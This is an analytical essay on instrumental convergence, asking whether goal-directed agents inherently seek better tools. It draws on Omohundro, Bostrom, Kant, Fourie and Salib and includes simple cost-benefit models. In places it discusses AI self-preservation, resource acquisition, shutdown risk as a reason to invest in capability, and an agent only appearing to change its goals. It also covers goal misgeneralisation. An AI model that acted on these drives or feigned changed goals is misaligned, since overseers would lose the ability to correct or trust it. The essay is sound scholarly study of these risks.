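# Technological Perfection as an Instrumental Goal: Do Goal-Directed Agents Inherently Build Better Tools?

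## What is technological perfection, and where does the idea come from?

Technological perfection is the goal of having better technology for turning what an agent has into what it wants, and many agents may share it whatever their other goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he listed it with four other such goals in an argument about how advanced artificial intelligence might behave. The argument is appealing because, if nearly any goal gives a system a reason to build better tools, people can expect the system to build them without knowing what it is for.

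Suppose a software agent's only goal is to finish a calculation that will take a hundred days. If it first spends two days rewriting the program, and the new version runs twice as fast, it will finish on day 52. The agent doesn't need to value fast programs for their own sake to have a reason to do the rewrite, because the rewrite helps it finish the calculation sooner.

Something close to this happened in September 2026. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wanted the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors and credits the result to joint work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The job took ten days and about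 30 GPU-years. The GPUs had been idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Here too, the better software was only a means to the factors. But a person had the goal and put the AI system to work on the tool, so the case doesn't show whether an AI system would pursue better tools unasked.

An *agent* is a system that selects actions because of the results it expects to bring about, or was shaped to bring about. This definition is deliberately broad and includes people, animals, companies and some programs. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with something else. "Wants" is shorthand for how the agent selects its actions and implies no feeling. A *tool* is anything an agent uses as a means, including hammers, software, written procedures and organisations.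 *Capability growth* is an increase in the range of results an agent can bring about, whether through better tools or through changes to the agent itself.

### Omohundro's drives

The idea that intelligent machines might build better machines goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", setting off an "intelligence explosion". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) quoted this passage at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, and then moved from what such a machine could do to what it would have reason to do.

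Omohundro's argument starts from the physical fact that anything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He therefore described a rational system as a device for converting resources into as much expected utility as possible (the value it places on possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Such a system can do better in four ways. It can get more out of the resources it has, avoid losing them (above all by staying in existence), obtain more of them, or find new ways of raising its utility. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies the drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

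Omohundro argued that a machine would be rational in this sense, even though people often are not, because an irrational system has "vulnerabilities", ways of wasting resources. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles until it runs out of petrol. Evolution removes such faults only in situations that animals meet. A system that can examine and rewrite its own program can look for them in advance, and has a reason to, since each one wastes its resources.

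More than one drive in this scheme leads to tool-building. Omohundro (2007) derived better algorithms, data compression and atomically precise structures from the efficiency drive in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that accompanied the talk. The creativity drive was to produce "new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices, and processes". A faster sorting program could therefore come under either drive, depending on whether one sees it as a way to save resources or as an invention.

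The better-known paper is *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro (2007) posted online that November and published in a conference volume the following February. Its topics are in a different order. Self-improvement comes first, with the claim that goal-seeking systems will have drives to model and improve their own operation. The acquisition and efficient use of resources come last, and creativity no longer has its own heading. The paper also defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition that later writers adopted.

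The case for self-improvement rests mostly on how long the benefits last. Presenting the paper in March 2008, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasoned that most actions affect one outcome, whereas a change to a system's own software affects everything the system does afterwards. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better "forever". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied the same reasoning to a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot has reason to seek a better search algorithm, because it only has to find and install the improvement once and then benefits for the rest of its working life. The sooner it does so, the more it gains. This is the hundred-day calculation without the end date, and much of the argument's force depends on that change, because a robot with one game left to play has much less to gain from a week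 spent on its search code.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers and described the underlying idea as the same. He added a general statement, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) compares this to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly every environment, so lineages with very different histories have evolved it. The commentary notes that Bostrom's claim is broader than Dennett's because it applies across different goals as well as different environments.

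Bostrom then named five goals that fit the description, including technological perfection. An agent with plans for the future has a reason to survive to carry them out (self-preservation) and to keep its final goals unchanged, since a later version of itself with other goals would work toward something else (goal-content integrity). It also has a reason to think better (cognitive enhancement) and to gather materials, energy and computing power (resource acquisition).

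Bostrom defines better technology, at its simplest, as "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". For example, a software agent might value faster algorithms, which let its mental functions run more quickly on the same hardware. An agent that has to build things might value engineering that lets it make a wider range of structures, more quickly and reliably, with cheaper materials and less energy.

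The second example already goes beyond the definition. Building the same bridge more cheaply is an efficiency gain, but being able to build a wider range of structures lets the agent make things it could not make before at any price. The words "at its simplest" allow for this wider reading, which is the one to keep in mind because most of the technologies Bostrom goes on to mention let an agent make new things. They include molecular manufacturing and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. "Perfection" is a slightly misleading name, since the goal is improvement and an agent may stop well short of perfect. What counts as "better" also depends on the agent's final values, and Bostrom weighs the gains against the effort and resources needed to obtain the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has.

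Bostrom combined under one heading what Omohundro had divided among several. Omohundro had treated algorithm design as part of efficiency and new devices as part of creativity. His 2013 version placed solar and fusion energy under resource acquisition, as new methods for using existing resources. Bostrom's heading also left out a part of Omohundro's efficiency, the principle that a system should divide resources among its parts so that the last unit given to each contributes equally. A computer that follows this principle might run better by moving memory from one program to another, without anyone inventing anything.

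Bostrom also avoided the word "drive". Bostrom grants in a footnote that the word is short and evocative, but it suggests the kind of mental tug that willpower sometimes resists. Filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in a modern society, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants. But very few people feel pulled to do it, and they do not normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return.

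The objection has some merit. Omohundro's definition doesn't require a feeling, but he did call the drives analogous to human ones and spoke of systems that would "feel the pressure" to increase their resources. The two terms also differ in meaning. A drive in Omohundro's sense is a tendency, so ascribing one to a system means predicting how it will behave unless something intervenes. An instrumental reason is a fact about what would help an agent, and the agent still has to notice it. Bostrom's answer is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise the reasons that apply to it. That is plausible for the superintelligent agents that the paper is mainly about, but less clearly helpful for weaker ones.

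### Tools, minds and resources

Three of the five goals are about becoming more capable, and the factoring job shows how they differ. To get the answer sooner, Weis could have tried borrowing more GPUs, which is resource acquisition; making the software do more on the same GPUs, which is technological improvement; or learning more number theory to choose a better method, which is cognitive enhancement.

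Resources and technology are fairly distinct, though each affects the value of the other. Bostrom observes that the value of a resource depends on what the available technology can do with it. Idle GPUs are no help to someone whose factoring program cannot run on them. Technology also affects how hard resources are to obtain. Once an agent can build one self-copying probe, it can obtain the materials of other star systems with little more effort than a single launch. An agent with poor technology may reasonably ignore resources that an agent with good technology would cross space to collect.

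The distinction between technology and cognition is much weaker, at least for software. A person who buys a calculator has a better tool but the same brain. Bostrom's first example of better technology, however, is faster algorithms for an agent's mental functions. Those algorithms are the agent's thinking, so the example would fit equally well under cognitive enhancement. The IEET commentary makes the general point that an AI is itself technological, so it would probably try to build new technology into itself.

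One experiment from 2026 narrowly counts as tool-building rather than self-improvement. Fortune (2026) describes a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly adjusted the training code and initial settings of a neural network. The network was a different and much smaller model, so the agent was improving a product, not itself. Fortune therefore says that this was not quite recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps optimising its own code and training. Still, the work is of the same kind, and the same edits would have counted as a step toward self-improvement if the agent had made them to the code for training its own replacement.

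Omohundro saw that building tools could easily substitute for self-modification. Suppose designers forbid a system to change its own source code, or even give it a kind of revulsion at the idea. The system could still build proxy agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or write a new layer of software on top of its basic program and improve that layer as often as it liked. Technically, the agent would have made tools without changing itself. A term like "capability growth" is useful because it covers both routes, and a rule that blocks only one may do little to limit the total.

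### Three meanings of "inherent"

The claim that goal-directed agents inherently pursue better tools can mean at least three things, and the arguments above often mix these meanings.

The claim that goal-directed agents inherently build better tools can mean that wanting better tools is part of having a goal. Omohundro came close to this view in a November 2007 talk. On his account, a goal-driven agent considers its possible actions and takes the one that best serves its goals. Improving itself helps with those goals over its whole future, so any sufficiently advanced AI will want to improve itself. Only the first of these steps is true by definition. The second is an empirical claim that an improvement is available and is a better use of the agent's time than the alternatives.

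It can also mean that better tools would serve most goals. This is the core of Bostrom's thesis, and it could be true even if no agent ever acted on it, because it is a claim about goals and situations. It differs from the first meaning in the same way that filing a tax return is useful to nearly everyone who has to deal with a tax office, whatever they care about, but is not part of having a goal. Defending a claim about "most" goals also requires some way of counting them, which the formal results address.

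Or it can mean that agents do in fact pursue better tools, which only observation can settle. Agents may overlook a better tool, lack the time for it, or be content with the one they have. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents optimisation problems, each with a first solution and a script that scored every attempt, and asked them to keep improving. On one problem, which asks for 26 circles packed so that their radii add up to as much as possible, Anthropic's Claude Code reached 2.63598844 in 16.6 hours, slightly above a published best of 2.63598308. But Liu and colleagues also found that the agents tended to settle for a good enough result, even though better solutions scored higher, and that adding one line to the prompt with a higher target score reliably pushed them further.

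## Does having a goal already mean wanting better tools?

If wanting better tools were part of having a goal, the coding agents that settled for a good-enough circle packing either failed to see what followed from their goal or never really had it. Stopping early is weak evidence for either conclusion. We can test the premise with a much older principle about ends and means.

### What willing an end involves

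In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason decides their conduct, "the means in his power which are indispensably necessary thereto". He thought this was analytic, meaning that it is true simply because of what willing an end is. A person who sets out to produce a result already thinks of themselves as its cause, and so as doing what is needed to cause it.

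Kant's example is bisecting a line. We need geometry to establish that the reliable method is to draw two intersecting arcs from the ends of the line, and nobody could work that out by reflecting on what willing is. But someone who fully wills the bisection, and knows that only the arcs will do, also wills the arcs. In practice they use a compass, but nothing in the example gives them a reason to design a better one.

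That is because the principle covers only necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying there would work. They can refuse to fly without being incoherent, since they may prefer to go by sea. A better tool is usually optional in the same way. In the hundred-day calculation, the old program would also have produced the answer, only later, so an agent that left it alone would not have violated the principle. Better tools become necessary when nothing the agent already has will do, as when someone who owns an aeroplane intends to reach the Moon and needs a rocket.

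Even then, on what philosophers call the wide-scope reading of the principle, a rational agent must either take the means or drop the end, so it could also satisfy the principle by giving up on the Moon. The principle also applies only to ends that an agent has adopted. Wallace (2001) points out in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that it doesn't require people to take the means to something they merely desire. Many people would like an expensive car but reasonably don't look for the job that would pay for it.

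Agents don't always follow the principle. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live, knows that the window is the only way out, and sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him. The man has no false beliefs. If willing the end guaranteed taking the means, this would be impossible, and there would be no point in telling anyone to be rational. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, therefore treats willing an end as a commitment to taking the means. On this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, a person can will an end without living up to that commitment, but then he fails by his own standard, as the man on the windowsill does.

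Korsgaard adds that someone whom timidity, idleness or depression always diverted from their ends would never really will anything, and so would not be an agent. Critics reply that this gives people no reason to take the means on any particular occasion, as long as they do so often enough. But taking the means often enough is sufficient for the question about tools. We would have no grounds for saying that a system had goals if it never did anything toward them. Some readiness to take means does seem to be part of being an agent.

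There is also a wider principle, which looks more promising for tool-building. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the view, common among philosophers, that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, provided it isn't full of holes. The means no longer has to be indispensable, so the agent with the hundred-day calculation has a reason to rewrite its program after all. (Sharadin accepts this principle but denies that Bostrom's more alarming conclusions follow from it.)

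The wider principle gives an agent only *a* reason, which other reasons can outweigh. If the flight to Alaska costs more than the job there will pay, the traveller shouldn't take it. Reasons can also fail to carry over from one means to the next. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny has to bake a loaf of bread and a cake. Baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf, but it would leave no flour for the cake. Tool-building can fail in the same way, because a tool is a means to a means. An agent could spend so long improving its workshop that it had no time left to make what it wanted.

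### From taking a means to improving a tool

Philosophers usually use "means" to refer to actions, which may or may not involve tools. In this sense, taking a means is just acting in a way that brings a goal closer. It requires a goal and a learned or built-in link between action and result.

Using a tool means acting through an object to get a result. An agent that picks the object for itself needs at least a rough causal model, a representation of what the object will do to other things. Making a tool is harder because the agent has to work on something that isn't useful yet. Its planning horizon (how far ahead it considers results) must cover both making and using the tool, and it must have spare materials.

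Improving tools for uses not yet known is even harder, because the agent has no particular job to guide the work. It has to expect further tasks, judge which tools are better without a specific task in mind, and have time and materials to spare from its current task.

A thermostat can barely be said to take a means to an end, and it does nothing beyond that. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) place motion-sensitive light switches near the bottom of their account of agency because they can only start one of a fixed set of responses. A thermostat is similar. When the room is cold, it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. If someone replaces the boiler with a wood stove, the thermostat will keep closing its switch, because it has no representation of boilers or stoves. The installer, not the thermostat, chose the boiler as a means of heating the room.

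Chai and Railton list seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They see little reason to deny that agents include a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, or a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef but cannot plan. If they are right, many agents have never improved a tool. The sea squirt larva, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, even reduces its own abilities. It digests part of its brain after fixing itself to a rock, when it has less need to process information.

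Within the game, the chess program seems to take all four steps. It will spend a dozen moves getting a pawn across the board to turn it into a queen, which resembles making a tool. It also moves its knights and bishops to good squares early on, before it has chosen an attack. But it can't change its own search code, even if that might help it win, because its only actions are chess moves.

Omohundro's chess robot nominally has the same goal, but it can act on the world outside the board. He imagines it seeking money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power for its algorithms. He adds that a system needs a precise model of its current design to redesign itself completely. So besides the goal of winning, the robot has actions that can change its own code, a model of how that code affects its results, and many games still to play. Those additions account for the tool-building, since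 an ordinary chess program has the goal of winning too.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does not close this gap, even though it became a champion by playing against itself. Chai and Railton report that its play improved as its developers took human input away. Its capability did grow, but the developers set up the training, and AlphaZero never had the option during a game of going off to practise.

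New Caledonian crows trim twigs into hooks and use them to pull grubs out of wood, so they can evidently work on an object for the sake of a later result. But a hook only has to be good enough to get the grub out. We would have to observe crows to find out whether they improve their hooks beyond that point, because we can't infer it from their having a goal.

How far an agent goes in developing tools depends on its situation as well as on what kind of agent it is. An engineer can build a lathe without knowing most of the parts that people will eventually make on it. But if a burst pipe wakes the same engineer at three in the morning, they will wrap it in tape and go back to bed.

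In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant observes that parents have their children taught many things because they can't tell which ends the children will later have. Yet he doesn't derive a requirement to prepare in this way from the means-end principle. Later in the book, he considers a comfortable man who would rather amuse himself than develop a talent. Kant holds that a rational being must will the development of its faculties because they are useful "for all kinds of possible aims", but he presents this as a moral duty, which binds the man whatever he wants. The man already has the means to his amusements, so even if Kant is right that he is doing something wrong, he isn't failing to pursue his goals.

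### The argument from Aristotle

An opposing view is that advanced AI systems have instrumental goals because of the kind of thing they are. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, begins with Aristotle's distinction between things that exist by nature and things that people make. An oak grows and reproduces because of a principle within it. A bed has no such principle and is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it for that purpose and people use it that way. If it burns, it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems as made things, with ends that developers and users impose through design, training and deployment.

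The argument then relies on what Aristotle called *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what must be the case for a certain end to come about. Bricks and beams, for example, are necessary if there is to be a house. Fourie argues that certain enabling conditions likewise become necessary once an AI system pursues an imposed end over a long period in a particular environment, even if no designer listed them. If training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce where the system operates, acquiring resources can become necessary in this sense.

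Fourie also allows for accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Training data, user requests and infrastructure can combine in equally unplanned ways and produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal.

Fourie concludes that engineers can't remove instrumental goals the way they would remove a bug. In Fourie's view, some pursuit of these goals is "constitutive of complex goal-directed artefacts", and people should manage it by shaping the systems' ends, constraints and surroundings.

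This argument is persuasive for means in general. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. People build such systems to have them find the means themselves, and a developer who trained that tendency away would make the taxi useless. But the argument supports tool improvement much less well, and Fourie mentions technological perfection only once, in a list.

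Hypothetical necessity is very close to Kant's indispensable means and has the same limit. A house needs bricks, but it doesn't need better bricks than the last house had. An end can also require something that the system itself never pursues. A bed must be roughly level for anyone to sleep on it, but the carpenter is the one who makes it level. Similarly, developers may supply the computing power or software that an AI system needs, and the system may never pursue either. To do so, it would have to detect the need and have some action available that would meet it. Fourie allows for this by saying only that a system's learned policy "may" come to include such means.

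Fourie's argument also depends on long planning horizons and particular environments. Fourie suggests shortening AI systems' effective planning horizons, so that acquiring resources and preserving themselves become less necessary. If that would work, having a goal isn't enough to produce those tendencies, because a system with a short horizon would still have a goal. Fourie seems to use "structural" to mean that a tendency follows reliably from a combination of circumstances, some of which a designer can change. This is a weaker claim than saying the tendency is inherent in goal-directedness. The accidental route supports an even weaker claim, because a tendency that arises by accident in one system may not arise in the next.

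The contrast between natural and made things matters little to the argument. As Fourie notes, Aristotle used hypothetical necessity to explain living things as well as houses. Whatever follows from it should therefore hold for oaks and crows too, and oaks don't make tools.

### Which agents have to improve their tools?

The strong claim is most plausible for an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, as Omohundro's rational systems do. If such an agent sees an improvement with greater expected benefits than anything else it could do with the same time and materials, it will by definition make that improvement.

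It is much less clear that every rational agent must be like this. In The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action II*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum describes spacing out on the subway on the way to work. At any moment he could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. Under decision theory, understood as a theory of what rational agents should do, he was less than ideally rational whenever one of these options had higher utility. Tenenbaum thinks the trip was perfectly rational, because he was riding the subway to get to work and he got there. On his account, a rational agent takes sufficient means to an acceptable version of its end, so an agent whose tools are good enough for that doesn't have to improve them.

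A defender of the strong claim could answer that this works for people because their ends are vague. Nobody has decided exactly how many novels they want to read, for example. A machine might have a numerical objective, under which a higher score is always better and only the maximum is acceptable. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim depend on the agent's design. Including an exact score in the instructions isn't enough either. The circle-packing agents had one and still tended to stop early until someone gave them a higher target.

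Even an agent that maximises has to consider all its goals together. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that surviving may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same holds for tools. A woodworker may want a table and also want to make it with their grandfather's chisels, so a computer-controlled router would be no improvement. Bostrom accepts a version of this, allowing that even a superintelligent agent with no rivals might have a final value that rules out some line of technology.

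So not every agent with a goal must want better tools. A thermostat, a sponge larva and a man who would rather amuse himself all have goals in the broad sense used here, and none of them has to want better tools. A goal does bring some readiness to use the means of achieving it. For that readiness to lead to continual improvement, the agent also needs the ability to change its tools, some understanding of what they do, enough future work to make improving them worthwhile, and a goal that merely adequate results don't satisfy.

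## When does it pay an agent to improve its tools, and when does it not?

How much future work makes an improvement worthwhile depends on how long the improvement takes and how much it helps. Bostrom's argument for technological perfection puts no figure on either. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An agent achieves its final goal by turning what it has, such as time, materials or computing power, into results it values.
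2. Better technology gives it more of those results from the same inputs.
3. For a wide range of final goals and situations, the extra results are worth more than the technology costs to obtain, learn and fit in.
4. Intelligent agents tend to notice such opportunities and take them.

It follows that many intelligent agents will probably seek better technology.

The first two steps are close to true by definition, and the fourth is Bostrom's point that intelligent agents tend to recognise the reasons they have. The argument is most likely to fail at the third step. Bostrom supports it with examples, such as faster algorithms and cheaper materials, but doesn't work out how large a gain an agent needs, which a simple model can help us do.

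### Building time and remaining time

Suppose an agent makes one unit of whatever it values per day and has T days left. It can stop work for k days to build a tool that multiplies its output by g from then on. If it carries on as before, it makes T units. If it builds the tool, it makes g(T − k) units. Building therefore pays when

g(T − k) > T, or equivalently T > kg/(g − 1).

This is a simpler form of the calculation a company does when deciding whether to replace a machine. If a tool takes ten days to build and raises output by half (g = 1.5), the agent needs more than 30 days ahead of it to benefit. If the tool raises output by only a fifth, the agent needs more than 60 days, and for a twentieth, more than 210. The rewrite in the hundred-day calculation took two days and doubled the speed, so it would have saved time on any job longer than four days.

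These thresholds explain why most agents would stop well short of perfect tools. People usually find the big improvements first, and later ones add less for the same effort. Suppose an agent with 100 days can build the three tools just described, one after another, at ten days each:

| Tools built | Output per day | Days left to work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 90 | 135 |
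| 2 | 1.8 | 80 | 144 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 70 | 132.3 |

The agent should build two tools and then start working. A third would make it faster but reduce its total output over the hundred days.

Two changes to the model make tool-building worthwhile more often. One is to let each tool speed up building the next one as much as it speeds up everything else. An agent with 150 days would then build the third tool, which it would otherwise skip. An agent with 100 days would still skip it, so even tools that help make other tools don't guarantee endless improvement.

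The other change makes a much bigger difference. Suppose 100 copies of a software agent are doing the same work, and one of them takes ten days off to write a better program for all of them. A 5 per cent gain is worth the time if they have more than 12 days left when it starts, compared with 210 for a single agent. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an improvement that would waste a single agent's time can be worth making for a large group.

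The agent doesn't have to be sure that the tool will work, either. With 100 days left, a ten-day project that might raise daily output by half increases expected total output if its chance of success is above about 22 per cent. If the project fails, the agent loses ten days of output but still has the old tool.

### Endless tasks

If a task never ends and the agent cares equally about every day of it, any improvement, however small, will eventually be worth the effort of making it. Omohundro's chess robot is in this situation.

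But an agent may care less about later results than earlier ones. Let d be the weight it gives to the next day relative to today, so a unit made in ten days counts for d¹⁰ of a unit made now. Without the tool, its output is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). If it builds the tool, it makes nothing for k days and then g times as much forever, which is worth d^k × g/(1 − d). Building the tool is worthwhile when d^k × g is greater than 1.

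For the ten-day tool that raises output by half, this comes to 1.11 at d = 0.97, so the agent should build it. At d = 0.95, output ten days away counts for only 60 per cent as much as output now, so the result falls to 0.90 and the agent shouldn't build it. The tool that adds a twentieth is worth building only if d is above 0.995.

The weight can represent the risk of being shut down rather than impatience. An agent that cares equally about all its future output, but has a 5 per cent chance each day of being switched off for good, should do the same calculation with d = 0.95. An agent that expects to last a long time therefore has more reason to invest in tools than one that may not last the month.

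The condition doesn't depend on the date, so a tool that isn't worth building today won't be worth building next year unless it improves or takes fewer resources to build. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that discounts the future and is deciding whether to keep launching space probes. The agent now gives little weight to the benefits of a launch in 100 million years, but it also gives little weight to the resources the launch would use, so discounting alone gives it no reason to stop at some later date.

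### Goals that can be completed

So far, more output has always been better. Suppose instead that the agent has to deliver a fixed number of units by day 100, and that extra units or an early delivery are worth nothing. If the order is for 80 units, the old tool is enough. If it is for 120, the old tool will fall short, so the agent has to build the new one, which makes 135. If it is for 150, neither tool is enough, and the agent has no reason to build the new one.

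Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep improving its tools indefinitely. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test whether there really are 32 and whether they meet the specification, then test again in case the first test was faulty. Each test adds less than the one before, but if nothing else would serve the goal better, the agent has a reason to keep testing and to acquire resources for it. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate resource acquisition, but the agent would have the same reason to develop better measuring instruments.

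The example depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that the agent gives up nothing it cares about by continuing to test. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each test finds and fixes nine-tenths of any remaining faults. The first test raises the chance of success by 0.09, the second by 0.009 and the third by 0.0009. If the agent cares one-thousandth as much about avoiding the effort of a test as it does about success, it will run two tests and stop. So an agent that cares even slightly about saving effort will eventually stop testing.

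### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom also names situations in which agents have little reason to improve their technology, and some of them fit the model directly. In the model, k includes the time it takes to learn a tool and make it work with everything else the agent uses. A machine that takes two days to install and eight to master adds ten days to k, and replacing fittings that suited the old machine may add more.

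Bostrom's best-known case, the Luddite handloom weavers, concerns g. Mechanised looms produced cloth more efficiently, but weavers who expected the looms to make their skills obsolete may have had good reasons to oppose them. g was well above 1 for a mill owner but may have been below 1 for a weaver who wanted to make a living from weaving, even though the machine and the cloth were the same. Bostrom concludes that we can judge whether a technology is an improvement only in a social setting and by a particular agent's values. So even if every agent pursues better technology, they may pursue different technologies, and some may try to stop others from getting theirs.

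An agent may also rely on somebody else. Bostrom notes, in discussing cognitive enhancement, that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence and knowledge of its own. The same is true of tools, since someone who can hire a surveyor doesn't need to buy surveying equipment. The IEET commentary adds that people hand over parts of their thinking all the time, and that this is one reason they are building AI systems. Somebody still has to make the better tool, but the agent that benefits from it doesn't have to.

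Unlike Omohundro, Bostrom doesn't expect an agent to find and correct every inconsistency in its thinking. He accepts that a clever bookmaker could take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, has little to lose from a few incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort.

Even a free tool that an agent never uses may harm the agent if others can see that it has the tool. For example, a country that acquires a weapon it never intends to fire may still lead its neighbours to arm themselves. In formal models, information never has negative value because the agent can always ignore it, but Bostrom points out that these models assume other agents can't see what the agent has.

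### An agent without rivals

A *singleton*, in Bostrom's usage, is an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which can therefore decide policy for the whole world. Even a superintelligent singleton might leave some technologies undeveloped, for five reasons. It may foresee no use for a technology. Developing the technology may take more resources than it is worth, perhaps because the singleton discounts the future steeply. The singleton may have a final value that rules the technology out. It may have made a binding commitment not to develop it, which still holds even if it has become inconvenient. Finally, it may be unsure that it will stay unified. A world government, for example, might avoid technologies that would help rebels, or that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce if the government fell apart.

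A singleton also lacks one of the usual motives for developing technology, the fear that a rival will develop it first. Bostrom nevertheless expects it to develop very advanced technology, including self-copying spacecraft and molecular manufacturing. These would help it shape the world to suit almost any preferences. The five reasons mostly apply to particular technologies, so a world government that refuses to develop new weapons can still want better solar panels.

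In the model, an enormous future makes even tiny improvements worthwhile. An improvement of one part in a million that takes ten days to make recovers that time after about ten million days, or 27,000 years. That is too long for any company, but not for an agent planning for millions of years. Better technology also reduces the resources needed for further expansion. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. Such an agent could still use materials from elsewhere to build computers that work out better uses for the region, and to build stronger defences around it. The benefits of expanding would shrink over time, but so would the resources required, and he thinks the process might go on indefinitely.

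Bostrom's argument that agents will seek better technology is a good one for an agent with a vast future, no opposition and a goal that extra matter and energy can always serve. It gives much less reason to expect a program to improve its tools when its task takes only an afternoon. Bostrom also says that uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

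### When the improved agent may want something else

A new hammer doesn't change what a carpenter plans to build, but if an AI system retrains itself or builds a more capable system to take over its work, the result may have different goals. Suppose, as before, that the system has 100 days left and can spend ten of them building a successor that is one and a half times as productive. If the successor keeps the original goal, it will make 135 units instead of 100. Suppose also that if it has a different goal, nothing it makes is of any value to the original system. Building the successor is then worthwhile only if the chance that it keeps the goal is above about 0.74 (100/135).

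That is a much stricter requirement than the 22 per cent chance needed for an ordinary tool, because an unsuccessful successor wastes all hundred days rather than ten. A longer future lowers the required chance only a little, since it has to be above two-thirds even with unlimited time. A larger improvement lowers it much more. If the successor would be ten times as productive, a chance of about 11 per cent would be enough.

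The threshold also depends on how bad a successor with changed goals would be. If it would still make half as many useful units as a successor that kept the original goals, the chance of keeping those goals has to be at least about 0.48. If it would destroy 50 units that the first system had already made, that chance has to be at least about 0.81.

One of Bostrom's convergent goals, goal-content integrity, may slow capability growth because it gives an agent a reason to avoid some of the changes that cognitive enhancement gives it a reason to make. He regards an agent's keeping its goals unchanged as in a sense more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can switch bodies or copy itself. Such an agent may accept being replaced if its replacement has the same goals.

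He does allow that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, for example to become a partner that others can trust, or to delete a part of its goal that takes up too much memory for how rarely it matters. The IEET commentary doubts the first example and suggests that the agent would more likely keep its old goal in reserve and only appear to have changed.

### Salib's argument against self-improvement

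In most cases an AI system could not be confident enough that its successor would share its goals, as Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the standard argument that AI systems much more capable than people would be dangerous to people, and applies it to an AI system that is considering whether to build something more capable than itself. (He allows readers to take words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

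An AI system that makes paperclips might try to give its successor the same goal by copying the score its developers used to train it. But that score probably counted only the paperclips the system made itself, since rewarding it for every paperclip made anywhere in the world would have taught it very little. The successor would then try to maximize only its own paperclips, and the two systems would compete for the same steel.

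The system could instead arrange for itself and its successor to share a single score. But training may not have given the first system the goal that the score was meant to measure. Perhaps it learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. A successor trained on the same score may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score higher, but a system that valued bending would see it as a failure.

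Salib gives a real example of training that produced the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI system to open chests, each of which required a key, in a setting where there were always more chests than keys. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half were useless. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib argues that an AI system couldn't prevent this problem in a successor by copying its real goals over, because those goals are scattered across billions of parameters that the system can't interpret.

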